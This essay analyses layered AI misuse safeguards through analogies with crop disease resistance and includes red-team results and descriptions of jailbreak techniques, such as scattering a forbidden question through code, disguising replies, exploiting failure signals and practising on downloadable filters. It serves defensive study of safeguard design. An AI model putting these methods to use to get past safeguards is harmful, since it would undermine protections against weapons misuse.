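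Simon named experience as another source of help, because people facing a new problem start with what solved a similar one. In the derivation, experience raises p, and layers magnify the effect. If knowing about earlier jailbreaks raises an attacker's chance at each of three layers from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the staged search falls from 3,000 attempts to 300, and a search for a way past all three at once falls from a billion to a million. Foresight therefore weakens the rarity argument even against an attacker who can't work in stages, though a million attempts is still a lot.

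Simon described human problem solving as "varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity", and he thought the selectivity came from feedback and experience. If a safe's dials are silent and a burglar has no idea how its owner picks numbers, a clever burglar has as many combinations to try as a stupid one. So the claim that intelligence defeats layers depends on the attacker also having information.

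### What the attacker needs for a staged search

The fall from 1/pᵏ to k/p requires that the attacker can either tell which layer stopped an attempt or test the layers separately. A solution to one layer must also still work when combined with solutions to the others.

A flaw in home routers shows how much an attacker can gain by learning where an attempt failed. Wi-Fi Protected Setup let a device join a network with the router's eight-digit PIN. The CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) explained that someone who entered a wrong PIN could tell from the router's reply whether the first four digits were correct. The eighth digit was a checksum, which anyone could calculate from the other seven, so an attacker who had the first half needed only three more digits. A full search therefore took at most 11,000 attempts, 10,000 for the first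 half and 1,000 for the second, compared with 100 million for eight unknown digits. The checksum reduced the search by a factor of ten, and revealing whether the first half was correct reduced it by a further factor of about 900.

Many routers also allowed unlimited guesses. One manufacturer, Technicolor, locked its routers for five minutes after five retries, and found in its own test that a full search would then take about 189 hours, or eight days. If the router hadn't revealed whether the first half of a PIN was correct, searching all ten million possible PINs at the same pace would have taken nearly 20 years, and the lockout would probably have been adequate.

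A chatbot could give the same kind of hint, for instance if the model declines requests in its own words but a filter replaces the reply with a standard notice. Hiding even part of this information helps the defender. If the attacker in the three-layer example can't tell two of the layers apart, they have to get past both at once, which takes 1/p² attempts, and then get past the third. The total rises from 3,000 attempts to 1,001,000.

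The condition that solutions must combine is harder to judge. Ashby pointed out that in a system made of separate parts, later adaptations leave earlier ones intact, whereas in a fully connected system a change anywhere disturbs everything else. The digits of a PIN are separate in this sense, because finding the second half doesn't undo the first. The parts of an attack written in ordinary language may interfere with each other. Suppose someone gets a request past an input filter by putting it in code, and separately finds that a long fictional story gets past the model's trained refusal. When the two are combined, the story may cause the filter to flag the coded passage, or the model may lose track of the code. If every new solution broke the earlier ones, the attacker would have to search for all of them at once, however well they planned.

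So the arithmetic doesn't by itself show that layers fail against people. It shows that their protection can collapse from a product to a sum, and that this depends on how the layers report failure and how attacks on them interact. (Where one trick gets past several layers, the attacker doesn't even need stages.)

### Choosing where to strike

So far the attacker has had to pass every layer of one defence. Most defenders also have several sites to protect and too little money to protect them all, and the best way to divide that money depends on whether chance or an opponent chooses which site is hit next. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out the best division for each case, assuming that damage at a site falls linearly as spending there rises.

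In a simple example, two ports, A and B, share a defence budget of 10 units, and one of them will be struck once. If undefended, A would suffer 100 units of damage, and each unit of budget spent there reduces that by 4. B would suffer 80, and each unit of budget spent there reduces that by 6. A storm is equally likely to hit either port, but an attacker looks at the defences and hits the port where the damage will be greater.

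| How the defender divides the budget | Damage if A is hit | Damage if B is hit | Average damage from a storm | Damage from an attacker who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 units to B | 100 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| In proportion to the undefended damage (5.6 to A, 4.4 to B) | 78 | 53 | 66 | 78 |
| 8 units to A, 2 to B | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |

Against the storm, the defender should spend everything at B, where each unit does the most good. Against the attacker, this is the worst plan in the table because it leaves A exposed. The best plan is to spend on A, the more vulnerable port, until the attacker would do equally well by hitting either port. Golany and colleagues show that this contrast holds in general. They also find that neither plan matches the common practice of dividing a budget in proportion. In this example, proportional division is second best in both cases.

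*Modeling defensive resource allocation in multilayered systems under probabilistic and strategic risks* (2025) extends the contrast to places such as schools, where an outsider has to get through several layers of defense to reach the people inside. The defender should invest more in the outer layers when the risk is random, but when the attacker is strategic, the defender should split the budget so that the attacker has no reason to prefer one layer to another.

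Someone attacking a chatbot can usually choose between routes. An attacker who has to pass all the filters on typed English may be able to try another language, an uploaded image or an older model that the company still offers. If a developer collects a sample of ordinary misuse and strengthens whichever safeguard fails most often in it, they are preparing for a threat that doesn't choose its route. That may be sensible for ordinary misuse, but a determined attacker will look for whatever was rare in the sample.

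Crop rust falls somewhere between a storm, which strikes regardless of defences, and an attacker who plans. The wind drops spores on strong and weak varieties alike, but the spores that land on weak ones multiply, so after a few seasons the epidemic is worst where the defence is poorest. Rust reaches the weak point through trial and error, and the losses give farmers some warning. An attacker who plans may be able to identify the weak point beforehand and attack there first.

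### When the attacker studies the estimates

The derivation treats p as a fixed property of a layer, like the chance that a component will fail. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that probabilities estimated this way can mislead when the opponent reasons. They criticise a formula that engineers developed for accidents and the US Department of Homeland Security adopted for terrorism. The formula multiplies the chance of an attack by the chance that it succeeds and by the resulting harm.

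One difficulty is that an attacker, unlike an earthquake, may know the estimates and respond to them. Suppose the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has seen the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. They would then choose the middle one, making the ranking wrong. A less confident attacker might instead copy whatever the defender ranks as most likely to succeed. The ranking would then be right only because the attacker followed it, and a random list would have predicted the attack just as well.

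Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can do their own research. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker with two plans, each of which would kill a million people if it succeeded against an unprepared defender. Both sides believe that plan A has a 30 per cent chance of working and plan B has a 60 per cent chance. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly for both, cutting the toll from either to 200,000.

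An attacker who knows no more than the defender will choose B, so the defender should prepare heavily for B. That saves 540,000 lives on average, against 480,000 for light preparation for both A and B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40 per cent chance that they learn it won't and switch to A. Heavy preparation for B still saves 540,000 lives on average, while light preparation for both now saves 576,000. The defender's percentages were correct, but they led to the wrong decision because the attacker would act on information that the defender didn't have.

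Brown and Cox add that better information for the attacker can reduce the threat. In the example, there is a 28 per cent chance that an attacker who can check both plans will find that neither works and call off the attack. A fungus can't be deterred in this way. But the attacks that do go ahead in the example always succeed, so the defender is still worse off, with a 72 per cent chance of a successful attack compared with 60 per cent when the attacker can't check anything.

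Records of past attacks can mislead too. In another of their examples, attacks of type A have succeeded 46 per cent of the time and attacks of type B only 11 per cent, so a defender would naturally strengthen the defences against A. What the defender doesn't know is that some attackers are well trained and others are not:

| | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
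| Well-trained attackers | 500 of 1,000 | 10 of 11 |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 | 100 of 1,000 |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 | 110 of 1,011 |

Type B is about twice as likely as type A to work for either group. It looks safe only because the well-trained attackers have hardly ever tried it, and they may start to if the defender makes type A harder. An AI developer could misread a log of failed jailbreaks in the same way. A filter that has stopped 99 per cent of attempts may be strong, or skilled attackers may not have tried to get past it yet.

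An attacker who waits for favourable conditions will succeed more often than one who strikes at once against the same defence. Someone attacking a chatbot, for example, could wait for an update that happens to weaken a filter. The relevant p is the one on the day the attacker chooses, which may be much higher than the developer's average over the year.

Brown and Cox still recommend a quantitative method. The defender lists the probabilities that an attacker might be acting on, given what the attacker could have learned, and chooses the defence whose worst expected result across that list is least bad. In the example with the two plans, the defender would accept less protection against the more likely attack in order to have some protection against both.

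### Real planners have limits

Few attackers fit this description. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, report a standing complaint that game-theoretic models of terrorism greatly overstate terrorists' knowledge and computing ability. The same complaint applies here, since most people who try to misuse a chatbot have never read its safety documentation, don't know how many layers it has, and give up after a few refusals. If the argument holds only for an ideal planner, it may apply to few of the people safeguards face.

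Shan and Zhuang tested how much this matters by modelling how to divide a real federal budget of $675 million among 47 American urban areas. The attacker may be strategic, seeing the defences and striking where the expected loss is greatest, or may strike according to fixed odds whatever the defender does. Planning for a strategic attacker was generally the better choice, even when the chance of a non-strategic one was well above 50 per cent.

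The two-port example shows how this can happen. A defender who spends everything at B loses 100 if the attacker is strategic and 60 if the strike is random. With the 8–2 split, the loss is 68 either way, so the split is better whenever the chance of facing a strategic attacker is more than one in five. Wrongly assuming a strategic attacker adds 8 units to the loss, compared with 32 for wrongly assuming a random strike.

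The result is limited by its assumption that a strategic attacker sees the defences perfectly, which is part of what the critics object to. *Optimizing defensive resource allocation in layered systems* (2026), which uses data on American school shootings, finds that a model built only for strategic attackers isn't always the better guide, especially when the attacker is very unlikely to be strategic. A developer worried about nuisance misuse by thousands of careless people could reasonably plan for the average case. But for dangerous weapons, where one competent attacker could do most of the harm, the asymmetry in the ports example is a better guide.

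Limits on money and patience also weaken the staged search. If there are three layers and each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of beating a layer, an attacker working in stages has about a 1 in 6,700 chance of getting through all three within 100 attempts. An attacker who has to beat all three at once has a chance of one in ten million. With 10,000 attempts, the staged search succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time, while the search for everything at once has a chance of about one in 100,000. Whether the layers hold against someone who can work in stages therefore depends mainly on how many attempts they get.

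A defender of the position can accept all of this and reply that the protection now has a different source. Joint mutations are rare without anyone enforcing it, and each extra gene multiplies the protection this gives a wheat field. The limit on attempts to break a chatbot's safeguards works only while the developer enforces it. If the attacker can beat the layers one at a time, each extra layer adds only another thousand attempts. At one cent per attempt, three layers would cost about $30 to get through and four about $40. If the attacker had to beat all three at once, the cost would be $10 million.

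Attackers can also relax their own limits by waiting, raising more money or opening new accounts, whereas a fungus can't raise its mutation rate. If ten people are each allowed 1,000 attempts and share their notes, they have 10,000 attempts between them.

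## The case that layered safeguards still slow an intelligent attacker

Developers who use several layers of safeguards rarely claim that nobody can get through them. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced a new set of filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It admitted that some universal jailbreaks might still get past the filters, but argued that attackers would need far more effort to find one.

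If that is right, layers can be useful even against someone who beats them one at a time. The extra work may deter the attacker, and every failed attempt gives the developer a chance to notice the attack.

### What a delay is worth

Quantitative resistance protects crops by slowing disease. Suppose each infection causes two new ones in a susceptible field and 1.5 in a partially resistant field. In the tenth round, the infections descended from a single case number about 1,000 in the susceptible field and 58 in the resistant one. The resistance prevents only a quarter of new infections per round, but by the tenth it has cut the disease by 94 per cent. The epidemic in that field ends when the farmer harvests the crop.

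Delaying an attacker helps only if something else happens in the meantime, because a chatbot, unlike a crop, has no harvest after which attacks stop mattering. The attacker may give up, or the developer may spot the attempts and close the account. Other people may also use the time to prepare, a benefit that the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) calls an "adaptation buffer". Building a system with any given ability gets cheaper every year, so dangerous abilities will probably become available somewhere without safeguards. Strong defences on the leading systems can postpone that, which gives governments and companies more time to strengthen their own protections.

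### From ten minutes to seven hours

The institute has measured how much safeguards delay attackers. Its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses before criminals do, looks for universal jailbreaks that get answers nearly as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give. By December 2025 the institute had found one for every system it had tested.

Its best-known result compares two unnamed leading models released six months apart. The red team wanted answers to requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the older model, and the attack worked 98 per cent of the time. For the newer model, an expert spent more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, developing a new attack that worked 89 per cent of the time. The increase came after several companies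 had added layers such as real-time filters and put more work into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

The two times aren't directly comparable, though, because the ten-minute attack was looked up after someone else had worked it out, while the seven-hour attack had to be invented. Only the first attacker has to spend those seven hours. If somebody published the newer attack and the developer left the weakness open, the next person might also need only minutes. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack, but a novice could avoid that work by copying an existing one.

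Progress has also been uneven. One model took 5 hours to break for biological requests and 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the red team's work, attributes this gap to companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of subjects. The institute needed only 20 minutes to break an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because users can strip out its trained refusals and switch off any filters. More capable models aren't necessarily better defended. In data from a public attack competition, a model's capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

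The institute doesn't appear to have published another comparison of this kind since, but there are later measurements. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the same red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Hacking is a different subject from biology, so this result can't extend the earlier comparison, but it suggests that at least one company now has good safeguards in more areas than biology.

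In July, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs for the four models differed more than a hundredfold. An attacker who can get the same help from any of the four has no reason to pay $14,000, so the delay from the strongest safeguards matters most when the less protected models can't provide that help.

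### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's filters show the benefits and drawbacks of layered safeguards. They are classifiers trained from a "constitution", which here means a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. For example, the list allows explaining the properties of household chemicals but not helping someone acquire restricted ones. A language model uses the list to write many sample questions and answers, both allowed and blocked. Other programs then translate the samples, reword them or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results.

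*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two classifiers. One reads the user's message. The other scores the chatbot's reply as the chatbot writes it and cuts it off if the score gets too high. Claude's trained refusal is a further layer.

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype, told them how the system was built, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could get answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got all ten answers, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail of an unguarded model's. When answers had to be similar in detail to the unguarded model's, no participant got more than six across all their reports.

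However, the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic to Claude, far too much for a real product. A filter that refuses this much would block many attacks even if it were poor at telling them apart from ordinary requests.

Sharma and colleagues also took a sample of the participants' messages and tried them again with different layers switched on:

| Safeguards switched on | Attacks that succeeded |
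|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Trained refusal | about 14% |
| Trained refusal and the classifier on messages | 2% |
| Trained refusal and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low, probably because participants disguised their questions so heavily that even an unguarded model often gave a useless answer. Each classifier added protection against these messages. But participants wrote the messages to beat the complete system. Someone facing only trained refusal would have written different ones, so the table can't show how hard each layer is to beat for an attacker who adapts to it.

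A second version from the same project was much more practical. Anthropic expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds for blocking and used smaller models as classifiers. On 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, the success rate fell from 86 per cent without classifiers to 4.4 per cent with them. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7 per cent.

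In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a version of the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a clear universal jailbreak.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so the five days measure how long they lasted without repairs. In normal use, it could have investigated people who kept setting them off.

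### What changed in January 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got around the older design. In one, the attacker scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless text, such as computer code, and had the chatbot put them together. In the other, the chatbot replied in disguised language that looked innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the question. Both kinds of disguise made the chatbot's answers worse, and so less useful to the attacker. One such attack cut its score on difficult science questions from 74 to 32 per cent.

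The researchers replaced the two separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the question. This made it harder for attackers to find disguises that worked, but took 50 per cent more computing power. They then added a first stage that uses little computing power, checks everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the chatbot already produces internally as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with the classifier's.

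Red-teamers tested all four designs. A serious break in this table means an attack that got more than five of eight answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's:

| Design | Red-team messages | Serious breaks | Breaks that got all eight answers | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
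| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one serious break took 30 hours to find. The reduction in computing is the most impressive result, because a company is far more likely to keep a safeguard on if it costs little to run.

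The gain in strength is less certain because so few breaks occurred. At the older design's rate, 198,000 messages would have produced 3.7 serious breaks on average. If breaks occur at random, there is about a 12 per cent chance of seeing one or none even with no improvement. The zeros in the table also don't mean the designs were unbreakable. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

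The fall in refusals is also smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final version's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper, but their own copy of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent. On a million ordinary requests, that is a fall from 730 refusals to 500. Both rates are far below the prototype's 44 per cent, so the newer filters are not strong simply because they block a large share of all requests.

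### When one success is enough

The main objection is that, for the gravest kinds of misuse, one successful attack may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose safeguards reduce successful attacks from 100 a year to one a year on average. A farmer who reduced infections by the same proportion would avoid 99 per cent of the damage. But if successful attacks occur at random, the chance of at least one success in a year falls only from near certainty to 63 per cent.

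The objection is weaker if successful attacks would be rare even without safeguards. If one would occur every ten years on average, the chance of at least one in any given year is about 9.5 per cent. Preventing 99 per cent of them lowers that chance to 0.1 per cent, which is almost as good a result as the farmer's. The value of partial protection against a catastrophe therefore depends on how many capable people are trying to cause one, and that number could grow as AI systems make more people capable.

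Developers also reply that an attacker who gets past the filter usually still doesn't achieve their goal. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise would need detailed, reliable help with most of the steps in a long technical process, and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Getting one forbidden answer is therefore more like infecting one leaf than a whole crop.

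### A task that needs 20 answers

Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model of projects, such as one with 20 steps, in which every step needs a good answer from a chatbot and failure at any step ruins the result. They assume that a person completes a step 95 per cent of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50 per cent of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on their most successful red-teamer, they give an attacker facing the filters a 60 per cent chance of a fully detailed answer and a 40 per cent chance of a half-detailed one. The attacker's chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77 per cent.

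The filters give poor protection against a one-step project, since they only lower the attacker's chance of success from 95 to 77 per cent. Over 20 such steps, however, they lower the chance of completing the project from 36 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

The chance of detection builds up in the same way. If the developer has a 10 per cent chance of noticing each harmful exchange, someone who needs 20 answers has an 88 per cent chance of being noticed at least once.

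These calculations, like the product rule for mutations, assume that the steps are independent. An attacker with a good universal jailbreak gets full answers nearly every time, which brings the chance of success back to about 36 per cent. An attacker who gets a vague answer can ask again. The attacker might also put all 20 questions to the chatbot in one afternoon and save the replies before anyone looks at the account. Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative and acknowledge that real steps depend on one another and that people can recover from mistakes.

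How much safeguards slow an attacker depends largely on whether the attacker has to keep returning to the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that they do. It sets out how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk from novices acceptably low. A red team measures how long it takes to get dangerous requests answered, with extra time added for replacing banned accounts. The developer then adds this to the time the project would take with an unguarded model. For example, a novice who can use one answer a day needs 20 days to use 20 answers. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days in total, the novice needs 60 days to have the same chance of success as with 20 days on an unguarded model. The developer then has to estimate how many people would persist that long.

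Clymer and colleagues also simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards stop working altogether. With their example settings, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, because novices still had to work through their projects. A developer who fixed the problem or restricted access within a month would have acted in time. Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month response time as arbitrary and the underlying model as a toy model with very uncertain settings.

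Clymer and colleagues consider attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They assume that none of these attackers can cause large-scale harm in under two weeks, and that more answers per day wouldn't help them much. These assumptions are plausible for laboratory work, where problems come up that nobody could have asked about in advance, but much less plausible for malicious software, where a single reply might contain most of what the attacker wants. Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is difficult to make where a few requests could cause serious harm, and they leave fast-developing threats as an open problem.

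Even for a long project, the time needed to find a jailbreak provides little of the protection by itself, because seven hours adds little to several weeks of work. The delay becomes substantial only if the developer notices the attack and closes the account or fixes the weakness before the attacker has all 20 answers, so that the attacker has to search again.

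## The case that lessons about deployment survive the change of attacker

Whether a developer notices an attack and responds in time depends on how it runs its safeguards, and adding more layers doesn't guarantee that it will do either. Crop scientists similarly distinguish a resistance gene from its deployment, meaning where and for how long farmers plant it, and what grows in the next field.

The third position is that these lessons about deployment are the most useful ones to take from crops. On this view, it matters less whether the rarity of joint mutations explains why pyramids last. Several rules of good deployment work by denying the attacker something, such as chances to practise, and an attacker who plans needs those chances too.

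### Four ways to deploy two genes

Suppose a breeder has two major resistance genes, A and B. The breeder could put both in one variety (a pyramid). Farmers could instead sow an A variety and a B variety together in one field (a mixture), plant them in separate fields (a mosaic), or grow A for a few years, then B, then A again (a rotation). The simplest plan is to grow A until it fails and then switch to B.

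In *Combining Selective Pressures to Enhance the Durability of Disease Resistance Genes*, a review for the REX Consortium research group, Bourguet (2016) expected pyramids to last longest. Mixtures, mosaics and rotations tied for second, and waiting for each gene to fail came last. The ranking is based on pesticide research, which suggests that defences last longer when a pest and its offspring are more likely to meet several of them. In a pyramid, every spore that lands on the crop meets both genes.

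Bourguet presented this order as a hypothesis because very few studies had compared the strategies directly. In one computer model, the pathogen evolved no differently against a two-gene pyramid than against a random mixture of single-gene plants.

The main experiment supported pyramiding, which combines resistance genes in one plant. Djian-Caporalino, Palloix and colleagues (2014), in *Pyramiding, alternating or mixing*, grew peppers for three years in soil full of root-knot nematodes, tiny worms that cause root swellings called galls. On a galling scale from 0 to 10, susceptible peppers scored above 9 every year, while peppers with two resistance genes never scored above 0.2. Peppers with only the stronger gene reached 1.6 by the third year. In the mixed plots, plants with the weaker gene reached 2.75. Rotation controlled the worms better than the mixture did. The trial shows that the pyramid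 protected peppers well, but it is weaker evidence of how long that protection would last, because no lasting population of worms able to overcome the stronger gene emerged in any plot.

*Effects of pathogen reproduction system on the evolutionary and epidemiological control* (Zaffaroni, Rimbaud and colleagues, 2023) compared the four strategies over a longer period, in 57,600 simulations of downy mildew on grapevines. When each virulence mutation had a one in ten million chance of arising, no strain able to overcome both resistance genes became established against a pyramid in 50 seasons. Against the other strategies, one did in 41 to 87 per cent of runs, depending on the settings. When the chance was one in 10,000, such a strain nearly always became established under all four strategies.

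The pyramid's advantage therefore depends heavily on mutations being rare, and it shrinks against an attacker who can work in stages. A developer with two filters could run both on every request, like a pyramid, or give half its users one filter and half the other, like a mixture. If an attempt has a one in a thousand chance of passing each filter, an attacker facing one half of the mixture needs 1,000 attempts on average. Getting past both filters takes a million attempts if the attacker has to beat them together, but only 2,000 if the attacker can beat them one at a time. Compared with the mixture, running both filters therefore requires a thousand times as many attempts in the first case but only twice as many in the second.

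Bourguet also lists four conditions that a pyramid needs, and these transfer more easily than the ranking:

| Condition for a durable pyramid | How it could fail for AI safeguards |
|---|---|
| The virulence mutations are independent | One disguise gets a request past several layers |
| No strain already has the virulence it needs | Someone already has a jailbreak that works on a similar system |
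| None of the genes has already failed | The developer reuses a filter with a publicly known weakness |
| The genes work in different ways | Two filters look for the same signs of danger |

When one of these deployment conditions fails, the attacker gets a shortcut. A human attacker can search for that shortcut instead of finding it by chance, as a fungus does, so the conditions matter at least as much against people.

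Bourguet defines the risk of a breakdown as its probability multiplied by the damage it does, and points out that a pyramid of resistance genes may make a breakdown less likely but more damaging, because farmers lose several genes at once. A developer that uses the same three layers of safeguards in all its products has a similar problem, since an attacker who beats them in one product may be able to beat them in the rest.

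### Don't expose the layers one at a time

A pyramid of resistance genes works best if nobody nearby grows plants with only one of those genes. In *Combining Single-Gene-Resistant and Pyramided Cultivars of Perennial Crops in Agricultural Landscapes*, Zaffaroni, Papaïx and colleagues (2024) simulated vineyards where some growers planted two-gene vines and others planted vines with just one of the genes. *Towards pesticide-sparing agricultural mosaics* (Fabre, Miclot and colleagues, 2024) describes the results for a landscape of 400 one-hectare plots. When virulence mutations were rare, even a small proportion of single-gene vines undermined the pyramid's control of the disease, because partly adapted strains could multiply on them.

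There were two main exceptions. When mutations were common, strains with both mutations soon arose anyway, so the pyramid had little advantage to lose. The single-gene vines also did little harm when virulence greatly reduced the mildew's fitness on every vine, including those where it needed virulence, because partly adapted strains then took a long time to become established.

The same rule applies to crops genetically engineered to produce insecticidal toxins. *Evolution of Asian Corn Borer Resistance to Bt Toxins* lists five especially important conditions for combining two of these toxins in one plant. One is that farmers don't grow the two-toxin plant at the same time as plants that make only one of the toxins.

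In France, mildew has already overcome a grapevine variety with two resistance genes. *Multiple geographic breakdown events of the Rpv1Rpv3.1 pyramided resistance in grapevine* describes severe mildew in 2024 at three vineyards planted with this variety, Artaban, which combines Rpv1 and Rpv3.1. Researchers tested 21 mildew strains from these vineyards. Nineteen could overcome Rpv3.1, ten could overcome Rpv1, and four could overcome the two genes together. Those four came from two vineyards and were genetically distinct, which suggests that the ability to overcome the combination evolved more than once.

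This doesn't prove that single-gene vines caused the failure. But Fabre and colleagues note that some hybrid grapes grown in Europe before the Second World War already had Rpv3 resistance, so the mildew had been exposed to one part of the pyramid long before anyone planted Artaban. The pyramid still helped. At least eight of the 21 strains must have been able to overcome either gene on its own, yet only four could overcome both in the same plant.

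The AI equivalent of a single-gene vine is a layer that attackers can test by itself. A company might create one by selling its filter separately, using it as the only protection on a cheaper model, or including it with a model that anyone can download. The mildew's partial solutions have to spread through a neighbouring field, but attackers only need somewhere to practise. A downloaded copy is ideal because nobody limits or watches the attempts.

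Suppose a chatbot has three layers, an attempt has a one in a thousand chance of passing each, and the attacker can't tell which layer stopped a failed attempt. Solutions found separately also work together. The number of attempts the developer has a chance to see then depends on how many layers are public:

| Layers the attacker can copy | Average attempts in private | Average attempts on the real chatbot |
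|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 billion |
| One | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Two | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| All three | 3,000 | 1 |

This lesson also holds against intelligent attackers, and it matters more because they can plan ahead. It conflicts with a long-standing principle of cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Publishing a design lets outsiders find its faults, but a filter has no secret key that its owner can change after someone copies it, and anyone with the copy can search it for mistakes. When Anthropic tested its prototype, it took a middle course by telling participants how the classifiers worked but having them attack the running system.

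### Don't plant one defence everywhere

A strain that overcomes a widely grown resistance gene gains an advantage. Planting different varieties reduces that advantage, and sometimes greatly reduces disease. *Relevance of integrated disease management to resistance durability* (Mundt, Cowger and Garrett, 2002) describes how East German farmers increased their use of barley mixtures from none to 92 per cent of the barley area during the 1980s. The severity of powdery mildew fell from over 50 per cent to under 10 per cent, and fungicide use fell by about two thirds. There was no similar fall in mildew in neighbouring countries that didn't diversify. In China, entire townships planted rice mixtures, and blast, a fungal disease, was 94 per cent less severe on susceptible varieties grown among more resistant ones.

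Mixing crop varieties slows disease partly because a spore from one plant often lands on another that it can't infect. Mixing AI safeguards doesn't give this protection against an intelligent attacker, who can send each attack to a system it works on. But a widely used safeguard is still a more rewarding target than a rare one.

How much diversity helps then depends on the harm. Imagine that 1,000 AI agents read a web page with a prompt injection that works on only one model. If all the agents use that model, the attacker captures 1,000 of them, but if they are divided equally among four models, the attacker captures 250. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one model to answer. If each model has a 10 per cent chance of a weakness that this person can find, and the weaknesses are independent, four models give them a 34 per cent chance of success. For them, diversity means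 more places to try. (If the models share their weaknesses, it does little in either case.)

Diversity can also have mixed effects in crops. *Models of Plant Resistance Deployment* (Rimbaud, Fabre and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 69 modelling studies and found that mixing varieties closely tends to control disease better but can make resistance more likely to break down, because it brings resistant plants nearer to the susceptible ones where new strains arise. The East German figures show that mixtures reduced disease, but not that the resistance genes lasted longer.

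### Limit the number of attempts

Farmers can reduce the number of spores, and so the chance of a virulent mutant, by removing infected crop debris, spraying fungicide or changing how they grow the crop. Rimbaud and colleagues conclude that any such measure should make resistance last longer, provided the pathogen doesn't adapt to the measure too. Mundt and colleagues found the logic convincing but said there were no properly controlled experiments on durability.

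There is better evidence that these measures reduce disease. In trials on potato blight in Ecuador, spraying a susceptible variety every week left 56 per cent as much disease as doing nothing, and growing a partially resistant variety left 46 per cent. Doing both left 9 per cent, well below the quarter or so that would remain if the two effects multiplied.

AI developers can limit attempts by capping the number of requests, checking who customers are, charging for access and banning accounts that keep triggering the filters. These measures don't depend on the attacker being blind. They also make extra layers of defence more useful, even against someone who beats the layers one at a time. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of beating a single layer, halving the limit from 100 attempts to 50 roughly halves the chance of success, from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent. With three layers, the same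 change divides the chance of getting past them all by about eight, from about 1 in 6,700 to about 1 in 53,000.

An attacker can respond by making better guesses or buying more accounts, much as a fungus can become resistant to a fungicide. A farmer who destroys infected debris also destroys any new mutations in it, but a banned attacker remembers what worked and can continue from another account. Limits therefore work best when accounts are hard to replace, and they don't work at all on a layer that the attacker has downloaded.

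### Watch for early breaks

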